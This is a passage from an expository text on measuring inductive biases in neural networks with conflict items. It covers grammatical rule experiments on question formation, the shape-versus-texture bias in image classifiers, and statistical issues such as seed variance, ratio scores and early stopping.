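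An additional task can also introduce its own third cue. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) tested versions of the language model T5 on forming questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. In the passive task, the object is always the second noun in the training sentences, as in "The raven observed the newts". The conflict items add a phrase to the subject, as in "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock", which makes the object the third noun. A network that follows grammatical structure should move "the peacock" to the front, and one that follows word order should move "the ravens".

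Most of the models moved the object every time, although their results on question formation varied. But in the published examples, the object is also the first noun after the verb, both in training and at test. A network could therefore find the object by locating the verb and taking the next noun, without representing how the words before the verb fit together. High scores on this task would then add little evidence for a general grammatical bias. Adding a relative clause to the subject would distinguish this shortcut from a grammatical rule. In "The salamander that saw the ravens applauded the peacock", the first noun after a verb is "ravens", but the object to be moved is "the peacock".

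### How a second data set reintroduced the missing evidence

Children learn many constructions at once, and evidence from one might resolve an ambiguity in another. McCoy and colleagues tested this idea by training a single GRU on two tasks. The training data supported only the grammatical rule for one task but remained ambiguous for the other. If the network had learned a general principle from the first task, it should have applied the grammatical rule in the ambiguous task too.

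At first, when the tense data was ambiguous, subject-agreement answers rose only from 4% to 17%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the two tasks' sentences were too different, because the question data contained auxiliaries ("my walrus does giggle") and the tense data did not ("my walrus giggles"). They added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, so the network had to turn "did read" into "do read" or "does read". This table gives the medians over 100 runs.

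| Training data | Questions ambiguous: main-verb answers | Tense ambiguous: subject-agreement answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous task alone | 1% | 4% |
| Both tasks | 9% | 17% |
| Both tasks, with auxiliaries in the tense sentences | 1% | 99% |

McCoy and colleagues traced the 99% result to sentences that the question data contained for another purpose. They did not attribute it to the transfer of a structural rule from questions to tense, although it looks like such a transfer.

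One of the statements that the network has to copy unchanged is "my zebras by the yak do read", in which the plural "do" directly follows the singular "yak". The same sentence is the correct answer to a conflict item in the tense task, "my zebras by the yak did read". The experimenters had kept the tense data ambiguous by withholding sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, but the question data included such sentences. This made the combined training set unambiguous about agreement, so the 99% is not evidence of a preference.

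This explanation also fits the other figures. When the tense sentences have no auxiliaries, practice writing "do" after "zebras by the yak" helps little in choosing between "read" and "reads", and the rise was small. In the other direction, the tense data contained no questions, so they could not supply the missing question forms, and main-verb answers stayed at 1%.

McCoy and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and call the apparent transfer "likely spurious". They did not rerun the experiment without the agreement examples. Two further runs would test the explanation.

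| Question-formation data added to the ambiguous tense task | Expected if a structural rule transfers | Expected if the agreement examples are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | High | High |
| No sentences in which a noun of the other number separates subject and auxiliary | High | Low |
| Only the statements to be copied | Low | High |

The middle row is possible because evidence for the main-verb rule does not require the auxiliaries to differ in number. "My yaks that do read don't giggle" distinguishes the two question rules even though both auxiliaries are plural. The experimenter can therefore remove the agreement evidence and keep the structural evidence.

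This case also shows a limit of using a second task as a check. McCoy and colleagues trained separate networks on the two tasks in their main comparison, so neither data set could contaminate the other. When one network trains on several tasks, the experimenter has to count examples by cue and label across all the training data, including examples from other tasks.

### Why "who is" decided the outcome

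An older dispute over question formation shows how to trace a result to a third cue. In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, Reali and Christiansen (2005) argued that ordinary speech to children contains enough indirect statistical evidence to distinguish correct questions from incorrect ones, even if children never hear a question of the relevant kind. They presented this as a challenge to Chomsky's argument for innate grammatical knowledge. They reported that their word-pair model chose correctly 96 times out of 100 and that simple neural networks also leaned towards the grammatical version.

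The result held whether the model counted word pairs or three-word sequences. *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (Reali and Christiansen, 2003), an earlier version of the study, trained both kinds of model on 10,082 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children aged 13 to 21 months. The word-pair model chose the grammatical sentence in 95 of 100 test pairs, and the three-word model in 92. But all 100 pairs followed the same template as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and its ungrammatical partner.

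The model multiplies together the probability of each word given the word before it, and chooses the version with the higher product. To allow for pairs that never occur in the training text, it averages two estimates:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_{i-1}w_i)}{c(w_{i-1})} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_i)}{N}$$

Here *c* is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the training text, and *N* is the total number of words in it. If the pair never occurs, the first term is zero, and the estimate depends only on how common the later word is.

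Kam and colleagues (2008) found that most of the success came from "who is" and "that is". They worked through the calculation for "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and its ungrammatical partner "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The two versions share the word pairs from "is the" to "boy who", so those pairs cannot affect the choice. The other three pairs in each version differ.

| Version | Pair and its probability × 100,000 | Pair and its probability × 100,000 | Pair and its probability × 100,000 |
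|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | "who is": 134.84 | "is crying": 0.04 | "crying hurt": 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | "crying is": 7.18 | "who crying": 0.04 | "is hurt": 0.03 |

The last two columns cancel because none of their four pairs occurs in the training text, so each probability depends only on the final word, which is the same in both rows. The remaining difference is between "who is" and "crying is", and it makes the grammatical version about 19 times as probable. Of the 134.84 for "who is", 127.66 comes from its occurrences in the training text. Without them, both pairs would have a value of 7.18 and the model would give the two versions equal probability.

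In Kam and colleagues' training text, "who is" occurred only 12 times and "that is" only 23 times, yet their estimated probabilities ranked second and seventh among the 391 distinct word pairs that distinguished the versions.

To expose the problem, Kam and colleagues had to change properties that the template held fixed. Writing more sentences on the same template would not have been enough. The model got 84% correct on a different set of 100 pairs, and its accuracy stayed between 83% and 93% even when they chose words to help or hinder it.

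| Test | Correct | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| "The" in place of "who" and "that" in relative clauses | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that move a main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The row with "the" tested whether any familiar word in place of the relative pronoun would help. "The" is very common, but "is" rarely follows it, so the substitution didn't help. The remaining rows keep the named cue, which is the grammatical rule for forming a question, but drop the convenient word pair, and none of them comes near the original result.

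Ties are hard to interpret here because only 32% of the word pairs in the test sentences occurred in the small training text, so the model often had no basis for choosing. A larger text might have helped, although Kam and colleagues cite later work in which larger samples, including speech to older children, brought only modest improvements. The Dutch test, with 40 pairs, already used more than twice as many training utterances as the English tests. Kam and colleagues tested only the word-pair model. Reali and Christiansen's neural networks might do better on the other kinds of question, but their published results cover only the original template.

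Reali and Christiansen's supporters could answer that the double use of "who" helps children, who might treat the two uses as one word and so learn about relative clauses from simple questions. Kam and colleagues reply that a child who confused the two uses would be likely to make errors such as "Hug the boy who is the dog barking at", and they know of no evidence that children do.

Kam and colleagues confirmed the original study's finding that speech to children contains enough statistical information to choose between these particular sentences. But the evidence that a learner could acquire the general rule from word pairs is now very weak, because the success in the original study depended on a pair that most questions of the relevant kind do not contain.

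In *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions*, Fitz tried to meet the criticism with a different statistical learner. It counts how often two words appear next to each other and how often one comes before the other anywhere in a sentence. Its task is to put the scrambled words of a question in order. Fitz trained it on 20,000 sentences of an artificial language resembling English, with no questions that contained relative clauses.

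He also removed the kind of cue that Kam and colleagues had identified. He wrote endings as separate words, turning "running" into "run -ing", which made "that run" a common pair in training. That pair would now favour the ungrammatical question "Are the boys that running are eating?" The 40 test questions included several auxiliaries and several kinds of relative clause.

The learner arranged 91.25% of them correctly, including 71% of the hardest kind, such as "Is a cat that a boy is chasing jumping?" It never made the error of moving the wrong auxiliary. Models based only on sequences of two or three words got no questions of the hardest kind right. Fitz's results therefore support Kam and colleagues on word pairs, but they also show that a learner without explicit grammatical trees can succeed on more varied questions if it has better statistics. The language was artificial and the learner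 was given the words each question must contain, so the results do not show that real speech to children would be enough.

### Why the list stays open

Balancing several candidate cues at once soon becomes impractical. Two named cues give two kinds of conflict item, and each yes/no candidate doubles the number of combinations. Five candidates give 64 combinations and ten give 2,048, which is more than the number of items in many conflict sets.

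Balancing the candidates one at a time takes far fewer items than balancing their combinations, but it can miss a combination that predicts the label. Suppose that half the sentences with each label are long and half have plural subjects, so neither property alone predicts the label. If the sentences with label 1 are all either long and plural or short and singular, and those with label 0 are all either long and singular or short and plural, the two properties together predict the label perfectly. A baseline that receives both properties and can combine them will detect this, but separate counts will not.

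A baseline can use only the properties that researchers thought to give it. This is why McCoy and colleagues could reject a general grammatical bias in the word-by-word networks more firmly than they could assert one in the tree-based GRU, where they called it only plausible. They did rule out the possibility that any tree would work. When they replaced the correct trees with uniform ones that ignored each sentence's grammar, the GRU's grammatical answers fell from 99% to 5% on questions and from 94% to 7% on tense. But all the sentences in both tasks came from one small artificial grammar, and some regularity of that grammar could still coincide with the correct trees in both. Sentences from another source would test for such a regularity but would also have regularities of their own.

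## Checking that the conflict items carry both cues

To build a conflict item, the experimenter has to separate two cues that always went together in training, and this can damage one of them. A pattern laid over a picture may hide the object's outline, and shrinking a picture may erase an object altogether. A network that follows the surviving cue will then seem to prefer it. These checks look for such damage:

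1. Show the finished items to people and ask them to identify each cue separately.
2. Test the networks from the single-cue controls on the finished items. A network trained on the main verb alone should still classify the conflict sentences by the main verb.
3. Let the network under study choose among all the labels it has learned, and count the answers that match one cue, the other or neither.
4. Report the accuracy for each cue beside any ratio of the two.
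5. Recompute the score on the items in which both cues proved recognisable.

The third step doesn't help with tasks that have yes/no labels, because every answer to a conflict item matches one cue or the other. A network that recognises neither cue will still seem to follow each of them some of the time, so the first two steps matter more for these tasks.

The fifth step can change the conclusion, as in this invented example with 200 pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another.

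| Recognisable cues | Pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape as a share of matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 28 | 28 | 4 | 50% |
| Texture only | 90 | 3 | 72 | 15 | 4% |
| Shape only | 20 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 93% |
| Neither | 30 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 40% |
| **All** | 200 | 47 | 104 | 49 | 31% |

The network seems to lean towards texture across all the pictures, but it shows no lean on the 60 that carry both cues. The experimenter should sort the pictures by the answers of people or control networks, because using the answers of the network under study would be circular.

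### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known conflict images of this kind come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is an image classifier that scans a picture for local patterns and combines them. The researchers tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The training pictures were ordinary photographs, not arranged so that shape and texture predicted the label equally well, so only the test half of the ambiguous-cue design applies. Texture may well have been the better predictor in many of them. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the right label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet's validation pictures. Even flawless conflict images could therefore show only which cue these networks rely on, and could not establish a preference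 in the strict sense.

Geirhos and colleagues made the images by style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two pictures. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the spatial layout of the network's activity resembles that for the first picture, and the overall statistics of the activity, such as which features tend to occur together, resemble those for the second. The new picture therefore takes its shape from the first picture and its texture from the second. One of the images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which also covers the background.

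The researchers used 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, drawn from 16 categories. They made five images for each of the 256 pairs of categories, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the shape and the texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 conflict images.

They also checked the source pictures and replaced any that at least one of the four networks misclassified. This check is useful but has two gaps. The object pictures still had their natural texture, so a network could have recognised a cat by its fur rather than its shape. A cue that is clear in a source picture may also be lost in the transfer.

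For each network, they computed

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where *n* with subscript *s* is the number of answers that match the shape and *n* with subscript *t* the number that match the texture. The result was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. For ten people who saw the same images, it was 95.9%.

### What the ratio leaves out

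The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue, so the ratio alone does not show what share of answers matched either one. Geirhos and colleagues plot that share beside their main results, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical networks.

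| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 2% | 90% | 8 / (8 + 2) = 80% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80 / (80 + 20) = 80% |

The second network recognises one cue or the other in every image, whereas the first usually recognises neither. With 100 images, the first network's ratio is based on ten answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, compared with about 71% to 87% for the second network. Adding images would narrow the first network's interval, but the ratio would still describe only the unusual tenth of images in which that network recognises a cue.

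The shape-bias ratio can also rise while shape recognition gets worse. Suppose a network gives 20% shape answers and 60% texture answers, and after a change in training gives 15% of each. Its shape bias has doubled from 25% to 50%, although it now recognises fewer shapes. Reporting the two accuracies beside the ratio is enough to show this.

### Which labels the network may choose

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels. Geirhos and colleagues grouped the relevant ones into their 16 categories and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues object that this can create matches. Suppose a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If "rabbit" is not in any of the 16 categories, the network's answer counts as "cat", and it gets credit for a cue that did not determine its first choice.

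Guesses among the permitted labels also distort the ratio. Suppose a network recognises the texture in 20% of the images, never recognises the shape, and guesses evenly among the 16 categories in the other 80%. One guess in 16 matches the shape and one in 16 matches the texture, which adds 5 percentage points to each. The network then gives 5% shape answers and 25% texture answers, for a shape bias of 17%, when it would be 0% without the guesses.

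Kim and colleagues scored CNNs on the stylised images both ways and reported these average accuracies.

| Labels allowed | Shape | Texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 21% | 75% |
| Restricted | 20% | 30% | 50% |

When all labels were allowed, three-quarters of the answers matched neither cue. The networks still favoured texture, but the evidence for this comes from a minority of the images.

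The restricted averages need some caution because they imply a shape bias of 40%, yet only one of the 14 CNNs whose individual ratios Kim and colleagues list exceeds 30% under restricted scoring. The averages and the individual ratios presumably come from different calculations. Allowing all the labels lowered ResNet-50's ratio only slightly, from 22% to 19%. So restricting the labels did not create that network's texture bias, though it may have made the images look easier than they were.

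There is also a good reason to use the restricted set, which is that the people in the experiment had only 16 categories to choose from, and choosing among 1,000 labels is harder. An experimenter comparing people with networks should report both scores and keep the "neither" answers in each.

### Whether the finished images show both cues

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the stylised images. Participants named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. They therefore named both correctly in at most 42% of cases, and in about a third if success on the two cues was independent. In one image, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another, a texture of clocks hides a bear.

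Given these figures, the human shape score of 95.9% may be so high partly because people could not tell what the texture was. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, but the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. Another explanation, suggested by the 42%, is that many of the textures were hard to name.

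The answer screen may also have contributed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that people answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each object. Anyone who saw both a cat and an elephant would have had a reason to look for a matching outline.

The human recognition results cannot explain why the networks classified the images by texture. People recognised shape more easily than texture, so if networks recognised the cues as people do, their errors should have leaned towards shape. An experimenter therefore has to test recognition separately for networks.

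Geirhos and colleagues came close to such a test for shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias on the same conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The training images and the conflict images were made with different style-transfer methods, so the network could not have succeeded just by getting used to the quirks of one method. A ResNet-50 must therefore be able to use the outlines in at least some of the conflict images. Because the 81% is again a ratio, we cannot tell from it how many images those are.

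The texture cue can also contain shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, as the texture. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a small bottle. Kim and colleagues found signs of this problem across categories. Networks' accuracy on the stylised textures was correlated with their accuracy on pictures that showed only shape, which should not happen if the two cues are separate.

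### Cleaner pictures and a plain background

Sketches would separate the cues better, and Geirhos and colleagues first tried something similar, showing people and networks black silhouettes and edge drawings of the same objects. The networks did much worse than the people, but this could have been because they did not use shape or because networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. The researchers could not tell which, so they chose stylised images, which have more natural image statistics and still put the cues in conflict.

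That was a reasonable choice, since a pure cue is of little use if the network cannot process the picture. But judging by the 4% and 21%, stylised images reduced this problem less than one would hope.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled each silhouette with a texture and left the background white. The networks showed a weaker texture bias on these images. The researchers considered these results much harder to interpret because the images don't clearly separate shape from texture.

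The background mattered a great deal. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, kept the stylised objects and faded the texture around them to white in six steps. They also changed the procedure to resemble experiments with children. Each trial had three images: a reference, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They recorded which of the two produced network activity closer to the reference's in the layer just before the one that assigns labels.

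ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials with the full background, but slightly preferred shape with a white background. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, reached 70–80%. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded.

Tartaglini and colleagues had changed both the images and the procedure, so either could have caused the different result. They repeated the first experiment with the original scoring for the networks trained on labelled pictures and found a very similar pattern, which points to the background as the main cause. The procedure still affects the size of the bias. On the unaltered images, ResNet-50 scored 2% by the new method and 22% by the old one.

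The new procedure discards no trials, but it also doesn't allow a "neither" answer, because one of the two images is always closer, even for a network that recognises nothing. A ResNet-50 with random weights showed a fairly strong shape preference in the first experiment, perhaps because the reference and its shape match covered the same pixels. The researchers tested this explanation by placing the objects at random positions. The scores varied more, but all the networks still chose the shape match in more than half of the trials.

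They then combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures that didn't belong to any familiar object. The preference for shape was weaker, and some networks preferred texture when the shapes were large. When the objects were also in different positions, the untrained ResNet-50 scored close to 50%. This version is the easiest to interpret because a score above 50% is less likely to come from overlapping pixels.

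A white background also leaves the cues unequal in strength. It removes much of the texture and sharpens the outline, much as enlarging one circle made it more available in Hermann and colleagues' experiment. No single setting is correct, so it is better to report the whole curve, as Tartaglini and colleagues did, than to choose one background and call the result the network's bias.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

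Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs, rather than using conflict images, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They weakened shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using 9 pieces for global shape and 36 for local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

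| Feature weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were cut into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues therefore reject the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture and conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

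The 80% and 28% accuracies are hard to compare directly because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' image measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while cutting the picture into 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference in accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that neither treatment completely removes the feature it targets and that both add artefacts, such as the edges of the shuffled pieces.

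Burgert and colleagues' results count against the idea that CNNs *need* texture, but they leave open which cue a network follows when texture and shape conflict. A network that can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its outline will lose little accuracy when one of them is missing. If someone paints stripes on a horse, the same network has to follow one cue or the other, and it might follow the stripes every time.

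Kim and colleagues also separate the cues, but show only one of them in each picture. Their shape pictures are white contours on black, and their texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised the shapes in 99% of cases and the textures in 87%, a much smaller gap than with the stylised images. To score a network, the researchers rank all its labels by how strongly it favours them and average the reciprocal of the correct label's rank:

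$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures and *rᵢ* is the rank of the correct label for picture *i*. A correct label counts as 1 if it is ranked first and 1/2 if it is ranked second. ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it was about equally sensitive to both.

Reporting the two sensitivities separately can expose a misleading ratio. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with small alterations designed to fool it, sharply raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the stylised images, from 22% to 74% in one of the strongest versions. On the separate pictures, the same network's sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its sensitivity to texture fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The higher ratio is therefore poor evidence that the network got better at recognising shape, although the two sets of pictures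 are too different to settle the matter.

Kim and colleagues find the earlier corrections incomplete. They say that Tartaglini and colleagues' filled shapes leave out local details of shape, and that the score is still a ratio. They also say that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine texture and depend on ratios. The criticism about ratios seems overstated in Burgert and colleagues' case, because they report a separate figure for each feature, divided only by the network's own accuracy on intact pictures.

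They also compared the methods on versions of ResNet-50 trained in ways that should have encouraged the use of shape. Only their own benchmark showed a significant shift towards shape for all four kinds of training. This is some evidence in its favour, but this depends on the training having had the intended effect, which a benchmark should be able to test.

Their benchmark has a more basic limit as a measure of preference, because its pictures never put the cues in conflict. Its shape and texture categories also differ, so an hourglass outline is compared with the surface of a strawberry. The benchmark measures well whether networks can recognise each cue, but finding out which one they follow requires pictures that contain both.

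The original finding holds in a narrower form. When texture covers the whole picture, the CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues tested classify by texture more often than by shape, whether the scoring uses 16 categories or all the labels. The size of this bias, and for some networks its direction, depends on how the experimenter made the pictures.

### When the network gets neither sentence right

In question formation, a network can produce a sentence that neither rule allows, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word. On the conflict items, nearly all their networks got close to 0% of the whole questions right, including the GRU that usually put the main verb's auxiliary first. The exception was the tree-based GRU, which got 69% right.

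First-word scoring, like the shape-bias ratio, ignores many errors. But the network could begin its question with any word in its vocabulary, and McCoy and colleagues kept every answer in the total, so they could check how often the first word was neither of the two auxiliaries. This was rare for most networks.

The check exposed one exception, a simple recurrent network with location-based attention. It began with the main verb's auxiliary in 43% of the items and with the first auxiliary in 45%, which leaves about 12% for other words. Assuming that every answer that didn't begin with the main verb's auxiliary followed the first-auxiliary rule would have raised the second figure to 57% and made a near tie look like a preference for that rule.

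The conflict sentences were probably not the problem. Training included statements of the same kind, which the network only had to copy, and most networks did well on an ordinary test that included such copying. An experimenter could check this directly by reporting copying accuracy on the statements used in the conflict set. A network that copies "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" correctly has both auxiliaries available, so its errors on the question must arise when it tries to transform the sentence.

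The first-word score is therefore good evidence of which auxiliary a network moves to the front, but weaker evidence that the network has learned either rule for forming questions. The evidence for the main-verb rule is stronger for the tree-based GRU, because it could usually produce the rest of the question as well as the first word.

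## Repeating the run and choosing when to measure

A conflict score can change when the experimenter retrains the same network or measures it later in training, even if the cues, training data and test items have passed every check. One measurement of one run therefore shows only one possible result. The outcome may depend on the seed because training accuracy can be perfect whichever cue the network follows.

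### A hundred runs of one network

McCoy and colleagues found the spread from 17% to 90% across 100 runs of their simple recurrent network with content-based attention. The median run got 100% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. An experimenter who had trained this network only once could have reported a strong preference for either rule.

The seed determined both the initial weights and the data order, so the spread across runs can't show which of the two mattered more. To separate their effects, an experimenter can train with every combination of five sets of initial weights and four data orders, which takes 20 runs.

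Other networks vary much less. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained transformers, the design behind most current language models, on the same question-formation task. Over ten seeds, the median share of main-verb answers was 0.03%, with almost no variation between runs. Experimenters therefore have to measure the spread separately for each type of network.

### How many runs a claim needs

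Suppose every run in a study follows "the". Some runs with other seeds might still have followed the main verb. If a share *q* of all possible runs would do so, the chance that *n* runs include none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with the same outcome | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
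|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

If five runs agree, nearly half of all runs could still go the other way. With Petty and Frank's ten runs, up to about a quarter could. To claim that fewer than 5% of runs are exceptions, an experimenter needs 59 runs without an exception.

When some runs differ, most reports understate the uncertainty. If 3 of 20 runs follow the main verb, the 95% interval for the true share is about 3% to 38%.

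Comparisons between networks need enough runs too. Suppose one network follows the main verb in four of five runs and another in one of five. If both networks were equally likely to follow the main verb, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one in five studies. With the same proportions over 20 runs each (16 against 4), chance would produce a gap at least that large in only about one in 2,800 studies.

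These calculations assume that runs are independent, so multiple checkpoints from one run cannot replace runs with different seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training, and all checkpoints from one run come from the same initial weights and data order.

### Two groups behind one average

Averages work well when runs cluster around a typical value, but on conflict items runs often split into two groups because each network ends up following one rule or the other. The following results are invented.

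| Main-verb answers in 20 runs | Mean | Median | Runs above 95% | Runs below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run at 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ten runs at 0%, ten at 100% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Eleven at 0%, nine at 100% | 45% | 0% | 9 | 11 |
| Nine at 0%, eleven at 100% | 55% | 100% | 11 | 9 |

The top two rows have the same mean, although the networks are undecided in the first and fully decided in the second. A confidence interval doesn't help, because the 95% interval for the mean in the second row runs from about 26% to 74%, and none of the 20 runs falls in that range. The median is also unreliable, since it jumps from 0% to 100% between the bottom two rows, which differ in the outcome of only two runs.

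*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) provides a real example. Its transformers, trained as language models, averaged about 75% on question formation over five seeds. Some seeds reached 100% and others scored lower, so the average poorly describes what a typical run learned. A plot with one dot per run avoids this problem, and where there is no room for a plot, the counts in the last two columns summarize the results well.

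### Runs that never settle

Some runs fit neither group. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on question formation with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Every 2,000 updates, they measured how often the network chose the main verb's auxiliary on conflict items. Accuracy on ordinary items was steady and nearly identical across seeds, but in some runs the results on conflict items kept rising and falling.

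They quantify the swings with total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here *T* is the set of checkpoints and Acc is the conflict accuracy at each. Suppose one run scores 90%, 92%, 90%, 91% and 90% at five checkpoints, and another scores 90%, 30%, 85%, 20% and 90%. The variation, averaged over the four changes, is 1.5 points for the first run and 62.5 for the second. Both finish at 90%, so a table of final scores would show no difference.

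The stable runs all ended near 0% or 100%, whatever the training data. The runs with intermediate final scores were still swinging. A score of 60% in this task is therefore more likely to come from a network that was still changing than from one that had settled on a mixture of the rules.

How many runs settled, and on which rule, depended on the statements that the network had to copy unchanged. McCoy and colleagues' data also included such statements. Qin and colleagues varied them while keeping the ambiguous question examples the same. In some statements, a relative clause interrupted the main clause, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In others, any extra clause came at the end.

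| Statements to be copied | Outcome on conflict questions, 50 seeds each |
|---|---|
| None | No run learned the main-verb rule |
| No interrupting clauses | No run learned the main-verb rule |
| 99% without interrupting clauses, 1% with | Runs usually settled on the first-auxiliary rule |
| More even mixtures | More runs kept swinging, and stable runs split between 0% and 100% |
| Only interrupting clauses | Runs strongly favoured the main-verb rule |

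The second and third rows show that low scores can have different causes. With no interrupting clauses, accuracy was about 25%, the level expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries. Adding 1% of them lowered accuracy to 0% because the networks now consistently applied the first-auxiliary rule.

The variety of grammatical structures in the copied statements also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct structures in sets where every statement had an interrupting clause. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks applied the main-verb rule only to structures like those they had copied. With about five to 20, runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the main-verb rule.

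The vocabulary had only 72 words and the sentences came from an artificial grammar, so these thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other material. With other material, two laboratories can probably still use the same ambiguous examples and the same network and see different spreads across seeds, because the rest of their training data differ. Removing the unstable runs would make the two groups look cleaner but would hide how often the training fails to produce either rule.

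### Transformers that stopped early

The choice of when to measure reversed one published conclusion, though the length of training turned out to be only part of the reason.

Petty and Frank trained three-layer transformers for up to 100 passes through the data, with early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out examples stop improving. All their networks got at least 95% of ordinary questions exactly right on average, and the transformers almost always moved the first auxiliary on conflict items. The transformers also tended to follow word order rather than grammar when the task was to change a verb's tense, insert "not", or work out whom "himself" refers to. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers are even more strongly biased towards rules based on linear order than recurrent networks are.

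*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) found much the same for one-layer transformers trained from scratch. Averaged over ten runs, the models put the main verb's auxiliary first in 7% of conflict items. They moved the first auxiliary in nearly all the rest, so the low figure reflected the word-order rule rather than random errors.

Early stopping is a sensible way to prevent overfitting when the held-out examples resemble the eventual test. In an ambiguous-cue experiment, the held-out examples are ambiguous, like the training examples, while the test uses conflict items. The held-out score therefore cannot show whether the network's behaviour on conflict items has finished changing.

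In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) continued training past the point where early stopping would have ended it. They trained transformers with two to ten layers for 300,000 updates, with ten seeds at each depth. At the best depth, average conflict accuracy on questions was under 40% at the early-stopping point and much higher by the end, though still under 90%. On the tense task, it was under 50% at the early-stopping point and had risen by the end, though it was still under 80%. They called this delayed change structural grokking, after "grokking", a network's sudden improvement on new examples long after it has mastered the training set.

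Murty and colleagues compared early and late measurements of the same runs, so the increase cannot come from a different architecture or data set, and it is good evidence that early stopping can hide the main-verb rule. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely made the change. But the count of successful seeds at each depth includes any run whose accuracy eventually crossed 80%. A run that swings as widely as some of Qin and colleagues' did can cross 80% once and finish far below it, so a count based on final scores would be easier to interpret.

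### What the network has to predict

Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures mainly to early stopping and unsuitable depth. Their training task also differed from the earlier one. Petty and Frank trained transformers to produce a question from a statement, while Murty and colleagues trained language models to predict every word of both the statement and the question.

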